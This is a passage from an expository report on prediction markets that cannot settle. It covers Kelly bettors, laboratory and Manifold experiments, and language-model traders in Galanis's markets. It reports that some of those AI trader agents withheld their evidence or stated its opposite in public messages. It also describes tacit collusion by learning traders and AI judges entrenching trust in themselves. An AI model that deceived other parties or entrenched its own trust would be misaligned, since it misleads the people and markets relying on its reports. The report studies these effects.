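The results so far require traders to interpret one another's trades. Markets can also improve when the traders learn nothing. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies traders who follow the Kelly rule, a betting strategy that maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. In a market for a yes-or-no claim, these traders divide their money between "true" and "false" in proportion to how likely they think each is.

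Suppose two traders have $50 each. One believes a claim with probability 0.9, so it puts $45 on "true" and $5 on "false". The other believes it with probability 0.5 and puts $25 on each. Together they have staked $70 of their $100 on "true", so the price is 0.7, the average of their beliefs. In general, the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

If the event happens, the holders of "true" contracts divide the $100 in proportion to their stakes. The first trader gets 45/70, or $64.29, and the second gets $35.71, so their shares of the wealth become 0.643 and 0.357. If they then bet on a similar claim with the same beliefs, the price will be 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757. If the event doesn't happen, the first trader is left with $16.67, and the next price will be 0.567. In both cases, the price moves towards the belief of the trader who predicted better,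 even though neither trader has changed their mind.

The market multiplies each trader's wealth by the probability that trader gave to the actual outcome, divided by the market's probability for that outcome. This is Bayes' rule, with a trader's share of the wealth in place of the probability that its beliefs are the right ones.

Beygelzimer and colleagues use this to compare the market with its best trader. They score forecasts by log loss, which is the sum over all claims of ln(1/p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. A trader whose total loss is smaller than the market's by D will have multiplied its wealth by e^D. If it started with a share w of the market's money, it now has a share w × e^D, which can't exceed 1, so D can't exceed ln(1/w). With a hundred traders who start equally rich, the market's total loss can exceed the best trader's by at most 4.6, however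 many claims they bet on. The traders don't need a common prior, and the result holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. But it only compares the market with its own traders, and if they all share a misconception, even the best of them may forecast very badly.

The same paper simulates a hundred traders with fixed, random beliefs who bet repeatedly on an event that has a 50% chance each time. The price closely followed the observed frequency of the event. By the fifteenth round the event had happened ten times, and the richest traders were those who believed its probability was near two-thirds.

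All of this movement came from settled bets. Until somebody announces an outcome, the two traders in the example keep their $50 each and the price stays at 0.7. Paying every contract its closing price, as Verifact does when it can't reach a verdict, wouldn't help. The first trader holds 64.29 "true" contracts, which would pay 70 cents each, and 16.67 "false" contracts, which would pay 30 cents each, so it would get back exactly its $50. The other trader would also get back $50. If an oracle settled the bets wrongly, whoever best predicted its mistakes would gain wealth.

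The process also takes time. Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, and two equally rich traders put the chance at 70% and 50%. The first trader's wealth relative to the second's grows by about 8.6% per settled claim on average, so it would typically take about 28 claims for the first to become ten times as rich, or about 28 years in a market that settles one claim a year.

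Traders who defer to the price make a market worse at arriving at the truth. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount is the same as betting the full amount on a weighted average of one's own belief and the price, so if everyone deferred completely, nobody would bet. When the simulated traders bet only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed volatile and behaved like an average weighted toward recent outcomes.

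### What human markets achieve

Laboratory markets can test pooling directly, because the experimenters hand out the evidence and so know what the price would be if it reflected everything. *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?* (Page and Siemroth, 2021) estimated how much of the traders' information reached the price in a set of such markets (664 from five studies, by Galanis's count). Prices reflected almost all the information shared by every trader, but less than half of the information that only some of them had, which is the kind a reality market mainly exists to collect.

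Some experiments have gone much worse. In those of Shachat and Srinivasan (2022), in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, prices had no correlation with what the assets were worth. They settled on norms that the traders had developed among themselves, so an observer who took a steady price as a sign of convergence would have been misled. In early experiments by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder in 1988, Galanis recounts, markets pooled information in some settings, such as when traders had a contract for every possible situation, but not in others. This fits the theory of Chen and colleagues, in which a full set of contracts always lets the market pool traders' information.

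Markets seem to do better outside the laboratory. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* lists many laboratory failures, but it also cites a 2017 comparison by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues in which prediction markets beat the average answer in polls of forecasters across 261 economic and policy questions. This is consistent with Page and Siemroth, because a market can leave out much of what its traders know and still beat a simple average. A market's accuracy may also depend on very few traders. Galanis describes research by Peter Bossaerts and colleagues, who found that in real markets using the logarithmic rule, informed traders were a small minority, and markets with them forecast better than markets without them.

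*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) tested whether traders correct errors in a price. The experiment used Manifold, a website where users create most of the markets, decide the outcomes themselves, and bet with a currency that they could at the time convert into donations to charity. Manifold's prices are well calibrated, meaning that about 40% of claims priced near 40% turn out to be true. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They placed bets that pushed the price up by 5 percentage points in one group and down by 5 points in another, and left the third group alone. The bets carried no information, so traders who knew the right price should have reversed the changes.

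They did so only in part. The gap between the raised and lowered groups started at 10 points, fell to 7.5 after a week and 6.9 after thirty days, and was still 5.6 after sixty. By then 46 of the markets had resolved, and those showed no significant effect on the price, though 46 markets are too few for a precise estimate. In the 771 still open, the gap was 5.9 points.

Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests two reasons why a meaningless trade can have a lasting effect on the price. First, traders have limited money and dislike risk, so they may stop trading before they have fully corrected the price. In a simulation with eleven traders who ignored the price when forming their beliefs, they reversed only about 40% of the change. Second, traders may take the new price as evidence. The more they did so in the simulations, the longer the error lasted, and if they deferred to the price completely,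 it never shrank. Agents have to treat prices as evidence to pool what they know, but a meaningless trade can then mislead them.

Markets seemed to recover faster when there was an independent source of estimates. In markets whose questions also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, 47% of the gap disappeared within a week, compared with 23% in the others. This comparison rests on only about 9% of the markets, and the difference is not quite significant by the usual standard. Markets with more traders also recovered faster, closing 33% of the gap in a week, compared with 17% for those with fewer.

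Manifold later introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and the researchers repeated the experiment in 110 of them, moving each price by 4 points. Prices again recovered only partly over the six days with full data. The recovery looked somewhat faster than in the earlier experiment, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

Colin Camerer got a very different result in an older experiment, published in 1998. He placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about twelve minutes later, and their effect on the odds disappeared within about twenty minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi point out several differences that might explain this, including the cancellations, a different kind of bettor, and the time to settlement. Racing bets settle almost at once, while many of the Manifold markets had months to run.

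## Do AI agents pool what they know when they trade?

Human traders pool their private evidence only in part, even when an outcome settles their bets. Galanis ran the most direct test of whether AI agents do better, using thousands of small markets in which every trader was a language model. The traders' combined evidence was always enough to determine the answer.

### Three traders and three facts

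The contract in each market pays £1 if Company X's profits exceed a million next quarter. This depends on whether its sales exceeded a million in each of three countries, A, B and C. Each country has an even chance of having done so, independently of the others. The traders know all of this, and they know which facts the others hold. They start with £1,000 each and take turns in a fixed order, using Hanson's automated market maker with b = 100. Their instructions list how far various purchases would move the price, so they don't need to calculate this.

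The markets come in four versions:

| Version | Each trader knows the result for | The contract pays if | What happened | Price after each trader, with perfect reasoning | Median final price of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One country | At least two succeeded | All three succeeded | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One country | All three succeeded | A and B succeeded, C failed | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | Almost 1 |
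| Hard | One country | All three succeeded | All three succeeded | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Two countries | Exactly two succeeded | All three succeeded | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

In the easy version, the first trader knows that A succeeded, so it should give the claim a probability of 0.75 and set the price there. If A had failed, it would have set the price at 0.25. The second trader can therefore infer from the price that A succeeded, add its own knowledge that B succeeded, and move the price to 1.

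All four contracts are separable, so in theory rational traders should reach the correct price in every version. In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with twelve teams drawn from eight models, ranging from small open models to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The median market priced the correct answer at 0.91, but the two harder versions did much worse than the others. Even in the easy version, only 69% of markets ended within 0.1 of the truth.

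The medium version is a weaker test of pooling than it looks. The third trader always trades last and knows that C failed, which settles the answer, so it only has to act on its own information. Even so, 15% of these markets ended with a price above 0.9 when the correct price was 0.

In the easy version, a correct final price can also be misleading, because the market can reach it without pooling what the traders know. In one published transcript, the first trader believed the claim with probability 0.75. It could have moved the price from 0.5 to 0.75 by buying 110 contracts, but it bought 534 and pushed the price to 0.995. It paid £465 for contracts whose expected payout, by its own estimate, was £400.50. The other two traders then bought 500 contracts each at almost exactly £1, which left them very little to gain. The correct answer was yes, so the final price was right, but the first trader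 had pushed it there before two of the three facts could influence it.

### Why the hardest version is hard

In the very hard version, each trader knows the results for two of the three countries. The contract pays only if exactly two countries succeeded. The first trader knows that B and C succeeded, so the answer depends on A, and the trader sets the price at 0.5. If B and C had both failed, the trader would have known that the answer was no and set the price at 0. The other traders can therefore infer that at least one of B and C succeeded.

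The second trader knows that A and C succeeded but doesn't know whether B did, so it leaves the price at 0.5. If C had failed, the second trader would have inferred from the first trade that B succeeded, and it would have known the answer and moved the price. Because it didn't move the price, the third trader can infer that C succeeded. The third trader already knows that A and B succeeded, so it should move the price to 0.

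The third trader has to work out what the second would have inferred from the first trader's price if the facts had been different. The "dirty faces" puzzle requires the same reasoning. In one version, three girls wear red hats, and each can see only the other two girls' hats. A teacher announces that at least one hat is red. The first girl says she doesn't know the colour of her own hat, and so does the second. The third can now tell that hers is red. If it were white, the second girl would have seen that, concluded from the first girl's answer that either the second or third girl's hat was red, and known that it was her own.

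The models described this puzzle fairly accurately when asked about it separately, but none seems to have recognised it while trading. In both of the harder versions, the stronger teams' prices mostly stayed near 0.5 and the weaker teams' prices drifted to about 0.75, although the correct price was 1 in one version and 0 in the other.

People find this kind of reasoning hard too. Galanis cites an experiment in which Kneeland (2015) estimated that 93% of subjects were rational, but only 44% could reason at three levels and 22% at four. No human teams traded in these markets, so the comparison is only approximate.

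Some markets work well even when the traders can't reason. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder in which programs that bid at random, barred only from making trades at a loss, allocated goods almost as efficiently as people did. But a trader in such a market only needs to know what the goods are worth to itself. A trader in a reality market has to infer other traders' evidence from what they do, and the market's rules can't replace that inference.

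### What helped and what didn't

Accuracy didn't measurably improve when the agents could post public messages, when they had nine rounds instead of three, or when their instructions told them to consider profits in later rounds. Galanis ran another 1,728 markets with a summary of the first results added to the instructions, and this didn't help either. The experiment was large enough to detect fairly small average effects of messages and market length, but it was less informative about the instruction to consider later profits. In the hard version, it could have missed an effect of that instruction even if the effect completely corrected the median market.

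Teams of more capable models had much lower average errors, mainly because they were less likely to end up confidently wrong, but the accuracy of the median market barely changed. Galanis measured capability with a published index that combines tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding. An agent's profits rose with its own score on this index and fell as the average score in its market rose.

The traders could have solved even the hardest version by telling each other what they knew, but public messages didn't help. An agent that reveals its evidence may lose a chance to profit from it, and most messages revealed little. The agents' private notes averaged about 84 words, and their public messages averaged 40. In the transcript above, the first trader told the others that its "analysis" made the claim look likely but didn't mention country A.

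Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each message revealed the agent's evidence, withheld it or stated the opposite. Agents withheld their evidence or lied about it more often in the three harder versions than in the easy one. They also did so more often after reading the summary of earlier results, which included the finding that public messages had no effect on accuracy.

The agents don't seem to have planned around the turns they had left. They were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, and a trader has nothing to lose by being honest on its last turn. But they were also more open in round 6 of nine-round markets, when the third trader still had a turn left, and the first two traders barely changed their behaviour on their own last turns. The third trader makes every move in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so the pattern may partly reflect its position.

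### Newer models

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three teams each used a single model, and a fourth combined all three. The table shows how often prices ended within 0.1 of the truth, within 0.1 of 0.5, or more than 0.9 from the truth. The remaining markets ended between these ranges.

| Version | Correct, January | Correct, April | Near 0.5, January | Near 0.5, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
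|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 3.9% | 0% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 4.6% | 0% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 37.6% | 66.0% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The newer models did better in the first three versions. In the very hard version they were right no more often, but prices near 0.5 replaced most of the confident errors. Part of the improvement comes from comparing them with January's weakest models. January's four strongest teams were confidently wrong in 16.0% of hard markets, slightly less often than the April teams.

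Stronger models released since April may do better in the hardest version, but the trend in this experiment gives little reason to expect it, because January's strongest teams had already replaced many confident errors with prices near 0.5.

### Other experiments with language-model traders

Results from other kinds of market are mixed. In a classic experiment where human traders regularly produce price bubbles, Henning and colleagues (2025) found that language models kept prices close to the asset's value. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), Saxena and colleagues had groups of six agents predict an asset's price over fifty rounds. They calculated the actual price from the agents' own predictions, then rewarded each agent for how close its prediction came. Some groups settled on the asset's underlying value, but others produced speculative bubbles, and more advanced models learned to exploit weaker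 ones. Verifact's fallback gives traders a similar reason to predict one another.

Language-model traders also bet less when they have to wait longer for an outcome. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reports simulations in which agents put 75% of their wealth into the market when the bets settled in four days, but only 17% when they settled in two years. A trader whose money is tied up for two years gives up what it could have earned elsewhere. The delay added only 0.72 percentage points of bias to the price. Paying interest on the bets raised participation to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Interest might also keep agents in a market whose bets never settle, but the agents in these simulations still expected an eventual outcome to reward them for being right.

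Zhang and colleagues gave six leading language models real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket for 57 days, according to *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026). All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged only about 1%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that trading losses don't prove that the forecasts were bad. An agent with a reasonable belief can still buy far too much, as the first trader in Galanis's transcript did.

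### Traders that learn to hold back

Agents that understand a market very well might pool less of what they know. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that learn by trial and error. Each trader has private information about an asset's value, while others buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value. A market maker sets the price from the total orders, so a large order from an informed trader moves the price towards the asset's true value and reduces that trader's profit.

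Suppose two traders know that an asset priced at 50 cents is worth $1. If both place large orders, the price rises almost to $1 and they earn little on each share. If both place small orders, they can earn more together, but the price reflects less of what they know. Each is tempted to place a larger order while the other keeps theirs small. The simulated traders learned to keep their orders small anyway, without communicating, and earned more than they would have by competing.

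Dou and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. When prices contain little random noise and many other investors don't respond to information, the traders learn to punish one another by trading aggressively for a while if they infer from the price that someone has placed a large order. This makes cheating unprofitable. Under other conditions, the cause is a flaw in learning. A trader may lose money on a large order through bad luck, conclude that large orders are unprofitable, and never try them often enough to find out otherwise. If all the traders make this mistake, they all hold back.

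In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to calling the traders' behaviour "collusion", because they have no agreement and no intent. The distinction matters for the law, but the price is equally uninformative whatever the behaviour is called.

These traders differ greatly from language models. They use Q-learning, which updates an estimate of how much each possible order will earn, including its effect on later profits, after every trade. They start with no knowledge and need many repetitions. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that similar algorithms setting prices for two competing sellers reached collusive outcomes within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, the algorithms learned punishments strong enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable. The language models in Galanis's markets had at most three turns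 each, were not retrained between markets, and showed little ability to plan across rounds. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about how such models behave without further training. They would be more relevant if an operator trained language models on their trading profits over many markets.

Hanson's market maker also gives traders less reason to withhold what they know, because as a group they earn most when the final price matches the truth. This incentive disappears if no outcome settles the bets.

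### Without an answer key

All of these pooling failures happened in markets that paid according to the truth, and Galanis's agents also had a correct common prior and knew what kind of evidence each of them held. Removing settlement would not help agents reason about one another, and it would make their failures harder to see. A price of 0.5 could mean that the evidence is balanced or that the agents have failed to combine decisive evidence, and a price near 1 could reflect three independent facts or one reckless purchase. Galanis could tell these cases apart only because the answers were known in advance. The less capable agents also tended to lose money when the bets settled, and without settlement they would keep their influence on prices.

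## Where does the price go when each check rests on another check?

An operator that has no outcome to announce can pay traders for predicting one another. Or it can appoint a checker to settle the claim, another to assess that checker, and so on. Both can converge on a price, but that price may depend on what the agents believed before they saw any evidence, or on how often checkers make mistakes in general, rather than on whether the claim is true.

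### Forecasting other people's forecasts

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper competition. Competitors picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice. A competitor who wanted to win would ignore their own taste and pick the faces others were likely to pick. But the others were doing the same, so the competitor had to guess what average opinion expected average opinion to be. Keynes believed that some people practised "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees" of this guessing.

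The example of models A and B shows where this leads. An agent whose own test favoured model A believes the claim with probability 0.8. Now suppose the operator pays it for predicting another agent's belief. The other agent's test gave the same result with probability 0.68, in which case that agent believes 0.8. Otherwise it believes 0.2. The best prediction is therefore

0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608.

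If the operator pays the agent for predicting what the other agent would predict, the same calculation gives 0.68 × 0.608 + 0.32 × 0.392 = 0.539. The next two levels give 0.514 and 0.505. For an agent with an unfavourable test, the sequence is 0.2, 0.392, 0.461, 0.486 and 0.495. Each level multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 0.36, so both agents approach the common prior of 0.5. If the prior had been 0.3, they would have approached 0.3. The end point doesn't depend on whether the claim is true or what the tests found.

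Here the agents only imagine each other's answers, so neither learns what the other found. In the exchange of estimates that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described, each announcement can reveal some evidence.

Samet (1998) proved the general result in *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors*. He imagines asking Eve what return she expects on IBM stock, then asking Adam what he expects Eve's answer to be, then asking Eve what she expects Adam to have replied, and so on. A value reached this way is called an iterated expectation. The answers always converge, and their limit is common knowledge, provided that there are finitely many possible situations, nobody gives the actual situation a probability of zero, and the questioner keeps returning to every agent.

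If the agents share a prior, the limit is the value they would all expect given only what is common knowledge among them, whether the questioner starts with Adam or Eve. Conversely, if for every quantity the questions could be about, each order of questioning leads to the same limit, the agents must share a prior.

Samet's proof treats each step as a move in a random walk. In the example, the walk moves between "favourable test" and "unfavourable test". At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.68 and switches with probability 0.32. After many steps it is equally likely to be in either place, wherever it began, so the expected belief is the average of 0.8 and 0.2.

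### When the agents start from different priors

Without a common prior, the answers still converge under Samet's assumptions, but the limit can depend on whose belief the questions are about.

Suppose Adam starts with a probability of 0.5 that the claim is true, and Eve starts with 0.8. Each knows the other's prior, and both agree that the tests are right 80% of the time. A favourable test raises Adam's probability to 0.8 and Eve's to 0.94, while an unfavourable one lowers them to 0.2 and 0.5. If Eve predicts Adam's belief, Adam predicts her prediction, and so on, the answers converge to 0.588. They converge to 0.744 if the chain starts with Adam predicting Eve's belief.

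Each limit is stable and common knowledge, but neither depends on what the tests found. A market that paid for such predictions could therefore settle at different prices depending on how the operator set up the questions. This could easily happen with AI agents from different developers, which have no particular reason to share a prior. *Higher-Order Expectations* (Golub and Morris, 2017) works out when such limits can be expressed in terms of the agents' differing priors.

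Di Tillio's *Iterated Expectations with Common Beliefs* also shows that the answers may never settle if an agent can give the actual situation a probability of zero. An agent that is certain of something false does this, and the weaker models in Galanis's markets often made confident errors.

### Prices that overweight public information

*Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) shows how ordinary trading can have a similar effect to asking traders an endless series of questions about one another. In the paper's model, an asset has a fixed value that becomes known only at the end. Each trader buys on one date and sells on the next, so cares about the next price, not the final value. Leaving aside random changes in supply, the price on each date before the last is the average expectation of the next date's price. On the last date, it is the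 average expectation of the asset's final value.

What one person expects today that they will expect tomorrow is the same as what they expect today, so for a single person all these expectations are the same. They can differ when they are averages across people with different evidence.

Suppose every trader knows a public estimate y of the asset's value θ, and each also has a private signal. Write α for the precision of the public estimate and β for that of each private signal, where a higher precision means smaller errors. If traders learn nothing from prices, the average expectation after k levels is

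(1 − w^k) × y + w^k × θ, where w = β/(α + β).

If public and private information are equally precise, w is one half. The true value then has a weight of 1/2 in average opinion, 1/4 in average opinion about average opinion, and less than a thousandth at the tenth level. The public estimate has the remaining weight.

This happens because everyone has seen the public estimate, including its errors, so it is a better guide to what other traders think than to the truth. A trader's private signal is a weaker guide to what others think because each trader has a different signal.

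Suppose the tenancy-law claim is false, but all the agents have read a misleading published benchmark that makes it look 80% likely. Each agent also runs its own test. In a large group, four-fifths get an unfavourable result and put the probability at 0.5, while the rest put it at 0.94, so the average belief is 0.588. When the agents forecast that average, their average forecast is 0.744. When they forecast the average forecast, the result is 0.785, and further levels approach 0.8. Together, the tests would show almost conclusively that the claim is false, yet each level of forecasting moves the price closer to the misleading benchmark's 0.8.

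Agents that run on the same language model may be especially prone to this. If they know they all learned the same popular answer in training, that answer is public information among them, and an agent with contrary evidence would still expect the others to give it.

In the full model, traders also learn from past and current prices, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. On every date except the last, the price, averaged over the random changes in supply, is further from the true value than the average opinion is. The price also adjusts slowly, because traders give too much weight to the original public estimate and to past prices. If traders are extremely risk-averse, they trade so cautiously that they can learn almost nothing from prices, and the formula above becomes correct. Traders who are indifferent to risk trade aggressively enough for prices to reveal the true value.

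How long traders hold their contracts also matters. Allen and colleagues consider a version with two trading dates in which the same traders stay until the asset pays out. When random supply hides nearly all the information in prices, the expected price equals average opinion on both dates, so the extra weight on public information disappears. An operator whose market settles on a distant outcome could therefore gain something by encouraging traders to wait for it, but this option isn't available when no outcome is coming.

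### A contract that pays its own price

In Allen and colleagues' model, the expectations eventually refer to something outside the market, because the last traders hold the asset when its value becomes known. Suppose instead that a contract pays its own final price. The final price must equal the average expectation of the final price, and every number between 0 and 1 satisfies this.

Suppose everyone expects the contract to close at 37 cents. Nobody will pay more and nobody will sell for less, so it trades and closes at 37 cents. An agent with a favourable test thinks the claim is probably true, but it gains nothing by buying, because a contract bought for 37 cents will pay 37 cents. The same reasoning applies at 5 cents or 95. If two agents have favourable tests, the best estimate of the claim is 94 cents. That price would also sustain itself, but the payments give traders no more reason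 to expect it than any other. They might settle on the opening price, or on a figure they have all read somewhere.

This argument assumes that no single trader can set the final price. With Hanson's automated market maker, a trader who knows it will trade last can set it. Suppose b is 100 and the price is 0.8. A last trader who moves the price to q gains

100 × [q × ln(q/0.8) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/0.2)],

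because the price it chooses also decides the payout. This is zero if the trader leaves the price alone and positive for any other choice. Pushing the price almost to 1 gains about 22, and pushing it almost to 0 gains about 161. The last trader does best by moving the price to the answer that the market thought less likely.

Verifact's fallback prevents the crudest manipulation of this kind because it pays only a price the company trusts. Srinivasan and colleagues try to avoid the problem by making every report public, so a later agent can combine the earlier evidence with its own.

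### Does a probability need something certain beneath it?

An operator could stop traders from forecasting one another's opinions by appointing a checker to examine the claim itself. Someone then has to check whether that check was sound, then check the second check, and so on. The philosophers C. I. Lewis and Hans Reichenbach argued from 1930 until the early 1950s about whether such a chain could support any probability. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) reconstructs the dispute and settles its mathematical part.

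Lewis held that "if anything is to be probable, then something must be certain." Suppose an oracle has accepted a claim, and the claim is true with probability 0.9 if the oracle's check was sound. That check was sound with probability 0.9 if the check on the oracle was sound, and so on. Lewis multiplied such probabilities together, which gives 0.35 after ten levels and 0.005 after fifty. An endless chain would give every claim a probability of zero, which is absurd, so he concluded that the chain must end in something certain.

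Reichenbach objected that Lewis had left something out: a claim may be true even though the check on it was unsound. If the claim is true with probability 0.2 in that case, the correct formula is

P(claim) = 0.9 × P(sound) + 0.2 × (1 − P(sound)) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(sound).

In a 1948 book, Bertrand Russell made the same mistake as Lewis. When Reichenbach pointed it out by letter, Russell conceded within a month. Lewis, who did not concede, doubted that the corrected calculation would converge to anything other than zero and challenged Reichenbach to prove that it would. Reichenbach died in 1953 without proving it.

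Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply the missing proof. Suppose the same two probabilities hold at every level. Replacing P(sound) with the corresponding formula for the check above, again and again, gives

0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.7² × 0.2 + … = 0.2/(1 − 0.7) = 0.667.

In general, if each level is sound with probability α when the level above it is sound, and β when it isn't, an endless chain gives the claim a probability of β/(1 − α + β). So Lewis was wrong, because a chain of checks can give a claim a definite probability above zero without ending in anything certain.

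### How the base loses its influence

Any actual chain has a last check, which nobody checks in turn. Call this the base. The table shows how much the probability of the claim depends on it:

| Levels between the claim and the base | Probability of the claim if the base is sound | Probability of the claim if the base is unsound | Weight of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
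| 2 | 0.830 | 0.340 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.555 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 0.676 | 0.648 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.667 | 0.666 | 0.001 |

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations". It is partly good news for an operator with ten levels of checks. With these error rates, even a complete change of mind about the last level would move the price by less than 3 cents.

If a court or a laboratory examines only the tenth checker in the chain, its verdict hardly affects the price of the claim, even if the verdict is always right. An outside check therefore needs to be close to the claims it is supposed to support.

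The price also gives little information about any particular claim. Every claim the oracle accepts gets a probability of 0.667, as long as the same error rates apply. If those rates are correct, two-thirds of the accepted claims are true and the price is well calibrated, but nothing in the endless chain helps a reader tell which third are false.

Better checkers make the base matter more. Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe a bacterium that has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother has it and 0.02 if she doesn't. With endless generations of ancestors, the probability that the bacterium has the trait is again two-thirds, but an ancestor ten generations back now has a weight of 0.74, and one a hundred generations back has a weight of 0.05. In the same way, a laboratory's finding could still affect a price many checks away if the checkers in between are very reliable.

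If the checkers improve fast enough from one level to the next, the influence of the base never disappears. Each level multiplies that influence by the difference between its two probabilities, which was 0.7 in the table. Suppose the difference is 1 − 1/4 at the first level, 1 − 1/9 at the second, 1 − 1/16 at the third, and so on. The product of these differences is one half, so even an infinitely distant base keeps half of its influence. In one such chain that Atkinson and Peijnenburg work out, the claim's probability would be 0.375 with an unsound base and 0.875 with a sound one. The error rates alone don't determine the probability, so Lewis is right that chains of this kind need a base.

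An operator that relies on layers of checkers therefore still needs outside evidence. The price depends on the checkers' error rates and, if the checkers are accurate enough that the base layer still influences the price, on whether that layer is sound.

### Where the error rates come from

The endless chain's result of 0.667 depends entirely on the figures 0.9 and 0.2. Raising the first to 0.95 would change the result to 0.8, and lowering the second to 0.1 instead would change it to 0.5. If an operator knows only that the first figure is between 0.85 and 0.95 and the second is between 0.1 and 0.3, the claim's probability could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.86, which is too wide a range to be much use as a price.

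Atkinson and Peijnenburg recognise that the rates have to come from somewhere. They compare their chain of bacteria with a fairy tale in which a magical power to turn princes into frogs passes from mother to daughter. The mathematics could be identical, but biologists can find the rates for bacteria by observing many mothers and daughters and counting how many have the trait.

An operator would similarly need a set of claims whose answers it knew and a way to tell which checks had been sound. It could pay for spot checks on a sample of its own claims. But the rates for claims that somebody can settle might not hold for claims that nobody can settle, which is where the operator most needs them.

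Someone could also ask for evidence about the rates, then for evidence about that evidence. Atkinson and Peijnenburg allow this, and suggest treating each rate as the end of another chain. They don't claim that this would persuade someone who doubts whether observation tells us anything about the world.

### Three old answers

The problem dates back to the Greek sceptics, who argued that anyone who defends a belief must give reasons forever, stop at a reason that has no support, or argue in a circle. Each option has modern defenders. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs, perhaps that an instrument gave a certain reading, can support others without needing support themselves. Such beliefs are compatible with the mathematics, but they may have little influence on a distant claim. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another. Two oracles that vouch for each other at the rates above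 would each be sound with probability 0.667, the same figure as for an endless chain, so a circle can also give a consistent answer. Infinitists, such as Peter Klein, hold that support can emerge from an endless series of reasons without anyone having to complete it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg add a way to calculate how little the remaining steps could change the answer.

The calculation doesn't show which of these views is right. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* argues that foundationalists can accept it, since infinitely many conditional probabilities may well justify an unconditional one. Atkinson and Peijnenburg see a real difference, because a conditional probability is only about what to expect if something else is the case, whereas a traditional foundation is a claim that something is the case. Podlaskowski and Smith (2014), in *Probabilistic regresses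 and the availability problem for infinitism*, accept much of the mathematics but warn against assuming that it rescues infinitism. Both sides agree that the conditional probabilities have to be justified too, and for an operator that matters more than the dispute.

### AI systems that judge AI systems

The regress that Forethought describes becomes more pressing as AI systems build more of the tools for finding out what is true, because developers may also use AI systems to judge whether those tools work. People could judge them instead, but their time would become disproportionately expensive as everything else became automated.

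The formula for chains of checks can show when errors would grow from one generation of judges to the next. Suppose developers train each generation on the verdicts of the previous one. A new judge decides a question correctly with probability 0.9 if the previous judge got it right, and 0.2 if the previous judge got it wrong. If careful training makes the first generation right 99% of the time, accuracy falls to 89% after one more generation, 72% after five, and 68% after ten, eventually settling at about 67%. A first generation that was right only 30% of the time would improve towards the same level. Errors therefore grow if the first judges are more accurate than that level, and shrink if they are less accurate. A careful start delays the decline, but only better training at each step, or new evidence from outside, can prevent it.

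Forethought expects the problem to be mild for forecasting, where events eventually show which tools were right, and worst for conceptual research. People are bad at telling whether an explanation has clarified something or merely feels satisfying, so a tool trained on their approval might become persuasive instead of accurate, and Forethought is concerned that nobody would notice.

Its suggested remedies are tentative, and it says it is unclear what a solution would look like. One is theoretical work on what it means for a tool to be well calibrated when nobody has the right answers to check it against. Another is to study how current tools fail and build better ways to evaluate them. A third is to study self-play, in which a model improves by competing or arguing with copies of itself, and look for forms that give some reason to expect more computing power to bring the model closer to the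 truth. Hubinger's method has this property in theory, at least for adding up long lists.

Forethought also recommends open tools that outsiders can inspect, with records that could help settle disputes about which tools to trust. Such records could show that a judge ignored evidence or copied another judge's verdict, and they would make it easier to measure the error rates on which a chain of checks depends. But a person or another AI system still has to decide whether the recorded reasoning is good, and on hard questions that may be as difficult as judging the original claim.

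Inspection would be most useful before people rely on a tool. Forethought warns that a tool that wins early trust may keep it without deserving it, especially if it continues to recommend itself. A reality market could become entrenched in the same way if people cited its prices as evidence and its agents then treated those citations as independent support.

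## Can a market settle on its own last forecast and still reward honesty?

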